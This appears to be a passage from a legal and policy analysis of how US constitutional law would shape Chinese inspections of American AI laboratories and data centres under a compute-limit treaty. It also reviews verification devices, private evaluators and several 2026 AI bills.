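Federal law already requires cloud providers to preserve a customer's records for 90 days when a government agency asks, before any court order. Orin Kerr has argued that copying private files in this way is a seizure. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), but its rulings do not bind judges in Texas. A preservation order that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it would be easier to defend in Texas.

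Congress could also require large developers to send Commerce a daily hash of their training logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about the logs' contents, but inspectors could use them to detect later changes. Inspectors would still have to compare the logs with the power bills, because the hashes would not show whether the logs were falsified from the start. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal agency already faces up to 20 years in prison.

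### Two buildings and two courts

Once Commerce approves the visit, it notifies both companies and asks for their consent. The data centre's owner can let inspectors into the building and show them its own equipment, but it cannot open the developer's files. Other customers may have machines in the same rooms and on the same network, so inspectors should see only the racks that the developer rents. Otherwise, they could expose the secrets of companies that are not under suspicion.

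If either company refuses, Commerce goes to court. A judge in California would normally handle the laboratory and one in Texas the data centre, and the judges might disagree. Congress could let one judge approve both warrants, as it already lets a single court issue a warrant for emails held by a provider anywhere in the country.

The data centre's location also affects any appeal. Texas is in the Fifth Circuit, which ruled that a private racing authority could not conduct investigations and searches while a federal agency reviewed only the penalties. Commerce could answer an objection based on that ruling by showing that its own official approved the visit before the inspectors travelled and that its officers would direct the search.

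Because China picked the developer on suspicion, the judge will probably want specific evidence. China might offer satellite images of the cooling equipment and a tip from a former employee, and the electricity bills could support the tip without revealing who gave it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. An American negotiator should ask for an exception for cases where a judge has refused a warrant.

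AI research changes too quickly for the kind of agreement that chemical inspectors rely on. A chemical plant's operator can agree in advance which tanks and records inspectors may examine, and the list may stay accurate for years, but an AI laboratory may rewrite its training code every week. The warrant should therefore limit the search by size and date, for example to all computing jobs above 10²⁴ operations in the past six months, whatever the developer called them. That limit keeps small experiments out of the search, but inspectors would miss banned research that needs only a few chips.

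If the companies get 12 hours to answer and the judge takes another 12, the officers can enter after about 36 hours. An appeal could add days, so the preservation order should stay in force until the appeal ends.

### Reading the logs without taking the model

The commerce secretary has formally appointed the American officers who lead the visit. At the data centre, Chinese inspectors count the chips, compare the number with the rental contract and read the power meters. At the laboratory, they work in a secure review room.

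In software patent lawsuits, the standard order of the federal court in San Francisco lets one side's experts read the other's source code in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection. They may not copy the code onto any device. An AI inspection could follow the same rules, with a Commerce officer operating the computer.

The inspectors would first see a numbered list of the developer's large jobs, with dates and total operations. They would choose which jobs to examine, and the officer would open each record after checking that the warrant covered it. The developer could black out details of its methods. If the developer had run 1,000 jobs and falsified the summaries of 20, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have a 64% chance of picking at least one falsified summary. If they examined 100, the chance would be 88%. They would still have to recognise the falsification,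 which the blacked-out details might make harder.

The model's weights should never be on the review computer, because someone who copies them can rent computers and run the model without paying to train it, whereas someone who steals the design of a chemical process still needs a factory. Inspectors can test the model by sending it questions on the developer's machines while an officer watches. The treaty must also let officers check the inspectors' notes and devices as they leave, because the immunity that inspectors usually receive would otherwise prevent these checks.

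Interviews require a different safeguard because, if banned research is a crime, a researcher may refuse to answer questions that could help convict her. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the government can compel her to answer if it promises not to use her testimony, or evidence derived from it, against her. This would secure her testimony but make it harder to convict her later. An American officer should ask the questions with the researcher's lawyer present, and tell the Chinese inspectors only the answers that the treaty covers.

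### The report and the American decision

Suppose the logs account for all but 40 days of the chips' work. The chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, roughly a third of the limit. The inspectors would report this figure but would not conclude that the developer had broken American law. The developer might show that it had rented the chips to someone else for those weeks, and the inspectors would include its comments in their report.

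The Chinese inspectors would take the report home, but the records would stay in the United States. Both governments could put seals on the container, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material, so that neither could replace the contents unnoticed. Beijing would have to rely on its inspectors' account unless an American judge allowed another look at the records.

Commerce would then decide whether to demand more records or ask a court to stop the run. If Commerce did nothing, China could suspend its own limits under the treaty. China could not fine the developer or switch off the developer's chips, so the developer would have no foreign judgment to challenge.

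### Machines that could replace some visits

Engineers are working on ways to check compliance with an AI agreement without sending inspectors into laboratories. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would put simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both governments had checked. Computers in the separate centre could, for example, rerun a small part of the developer's work and report only whether the results matched.

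Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblowing and interviews could begin fairly soon, but a determined state could probably evade the technical checks until engineers have done much more work on them.

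A device attached to the chips would remove the Appointments Clause problem of foreigners searching the building, but not the Fourth Amendment problem, because the government would still be compelling the company to reveal its activities. If the device reported only total operations, a court might treat it like an electricity meter. If it recorded code or data, the record should stay encrypted until a judge approved opening it.

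The device could also be a taking under *Loretto*, which concerned a cable company's box on a landlord's roof. But the Supreme Court suggested in a footnote to that decision that the result might differ if the landlord had owned the equipment. Congress could therefore require chip makers to build the device into new chips, so that developers would own it. China would worry that an owner could tamper with it, so both governments would have to check the design and inspect samples.

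Whoever can update the device's software can change what it enforces. Commerce should approve each update, for the same reason it should approve each new computing threshold. Baker and colleagues warn about mechanisms that can enforce rules as well as verify them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. An American company would have a much stronger complaint if Beijing could turn off its chips than if Beijing could only read a number.

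A neutral data centre would remove the need to enter private premises for some checks, but the developer would still have to send code or model weights there. If the centre were abroad, sending them would be an export, and a Fourth Amendment claim against the foreign staff would fail. A centre on US government land would be easier to protect and would not occupy the developer's property, but the government might still owe compensation if the developer's secrets leaked.

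These tools could become more important if developers learn to train one model across many small data centres. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will be possible with little loss of efficiency. Inspecting 50 sites might require the consent of 50 owners or warrants from courts across the country, whereas devices in the chips would already be in place.

Whistleblowers raise fewer constitutional problems, because an employee who volunteers information is not carrying out a government search. But officials who asked an employee to copy particular files would risk turning that person into a government agent. Federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials to report a suspected crime. That protection does not cover disclosures to a foreign government or an international agency, so a treaty's hotline should connect to an American office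 unless Congress extends the protection.

### Evaluators with desks and badges

Private evaluators could do some of the work without government inspectors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to invite an outside safety team into the company. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough 2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, and access to training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings, including what access the company had granted or refused, without its editorial control. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support within hours, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

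Evaluators who enter at the company's invitation do not need a warrant or an appointment as federal officers. If the government told them what to look for, they could become its agents and the Fourth Amendment would apply. They should therefore choose their own questions, and Commerce should read what they publish or ask the developer for what they don't.

The right to publish refusals matters for a treaty because a foreign government that could not force a company to admit an evaluator could still learn that the company had kept one away from a training run. That might prompt a formal request for inspection. The weakness is that a company can withdraw an invitation. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

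The September accord at the White House similarly relies on companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures as voluntary, including internal and external auditors who assess safety. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". Because the accord does not force anyone to admit the auditors, they need no constitutional authority, but China also gets little assurance from it.

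An exchange of private evaluators with China would face another obstacle, because Chinese regulators do not give independent outsiders ongoing access to laboratories. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the regulators themselves can already inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Beijing could order its regulators to share findings more easily than Washington could, but American officials would have to trust those regulators, and China's rules might not cover a model that a Chinese company used only internally.

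### Whether a private regulator would be constitutional

Some officials want a private body with more power than an invited evaluator. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation that regulates American securities brokers. Supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it writes rules, examines firms and punishes members. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Senator Dave McCormick and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters of an AI version. Membership would be compulsory, the industry would fund the body, and a federal agency could overrule it.

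Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA itself breaches the Appointments Clause because the people who examine firms, enforce securities law and write rules for it were not properly appointed. The foundation had made the same argument shortly before in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Morgan concludes that Congress cannot copy FINRA's structure for AI because that structure was never lawful.

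Defenders can reply that the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its discipline. The Supreme Court similarly accepted a private helper in *Consumers' Research* because the agency kept the final say. That case concerned delegation, so it answers only part of Morgan's argument. On appointments, defenders can cite *Free Enterprise Fund*, in which the Court contrasted the government-created accounting board with the securities industry's self-regulatory organisations. Brokers founded FINRA's predecessor in 1939 under a 1938 federal law.

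An AI regulator would have more trouble relying on that contrast. If Congress created the regulator from scratch and required developers to join, it would look more like the accounting board. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthens Morgan's case, because Chief Justice Roberts treated investigating whether businesses comply with federal law as executive power.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, suggests how Congress could reduce the problem. The court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. It let FINRA's hearing continue and did not decide whether FINRA's officers needed federal appointments. An AI body could similarly examine developers and recommend action, with a Commerce Department official deciding before any penalty or closure took effect. Public companies have had to hire independent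 auditors since the 1930s, and finding errors in the accounts does not make those auditors federal officers.

Morgan is probably right that a private body could not make final decisions about AI developers without federal approval, but he goes too far in rejecting every version of the model for that reason. Still, a private regulator could not solve the treaty problem by admitting Chinese inspectors on its own authority, because it would be delegating a power it may not have.

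### Bills that a treaty could use

None of the main AI bills in Congress in late 2026 appears to let foreign inspectors enter a laboratory. The most useful starting point is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in the House that summer. It would require the largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a private verification body licensed by the Commerce Department.

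The developer would have to give the verifier timely access to its records, staff and systems, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets. The verifier would report at least every six months, and an under secretary of commerce could order an extra assessment at any time. Commerce could see the unredacted report and the material behind it. A treaty could use this process by letting China put a question to Commerce, which would order an assessment and send back an answer.

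The access clause might need amending because it does not provide for a judge to hear the developer's objection before the developer must comply, and the fines would very likely make the verifier's visit a government search under *Skinner*. Congress could avoid a dispute over *Patel* by suspending the fines while a judge considers a prompt challenge. The disclosure provisions name American officials as recipients, so Congress would also have to authorise Commerce to share findings with China.

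Two other provisions of the FRONTIER Act could obstruct a treaty. The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again if the treaty's limit later fell to 10²⁵. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this procedure as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a model on that ground. A treaty statute that let officials stop a dangerous run would therefore have to refer expressly to the section creating this procedure, or a developer could ask a court to declare an order to stop unenforceable.

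The text may change soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was revising the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. An AI treaty might restrict this kind of research.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would also have to supply information about training and safety tests. The government would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. A June executive order created only voluntary access and ruled out any compulsory licence. The bill would be of little help to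 China, because a model's release triggers the review and the reviewer is an American intelligence agency, whose word Beijing would be unlikely to accept.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would cover systems that companies offer to others, so a secret training run might fall outside it. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. Yoo similarly suggests separating treaty inspections from punishment.

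Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to do so. Leaving the decision to a judge would answer most objections to foreign or private parties making it. But the judge could act only against a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and a developer could exceed a treaty's computing limit without creating such a risk.

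Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would change the constitutional position more than any other proposal. It would require AI companies to obtain public charters and renew them every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities. A charter would strengthen the argument that AI is a closely regulated industry and that companies accept inspection in return for permission to operate. Testing in government facilities would also reduce the need to enter private ones, though it would not reveal training that a company had hidden.

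Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in AI safety but expects divided government to make new laws uncertain. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes if every senator took part. A statute that lets American officials examine developers would need far fewer votes, and Congress could pass it before any treaty exists.
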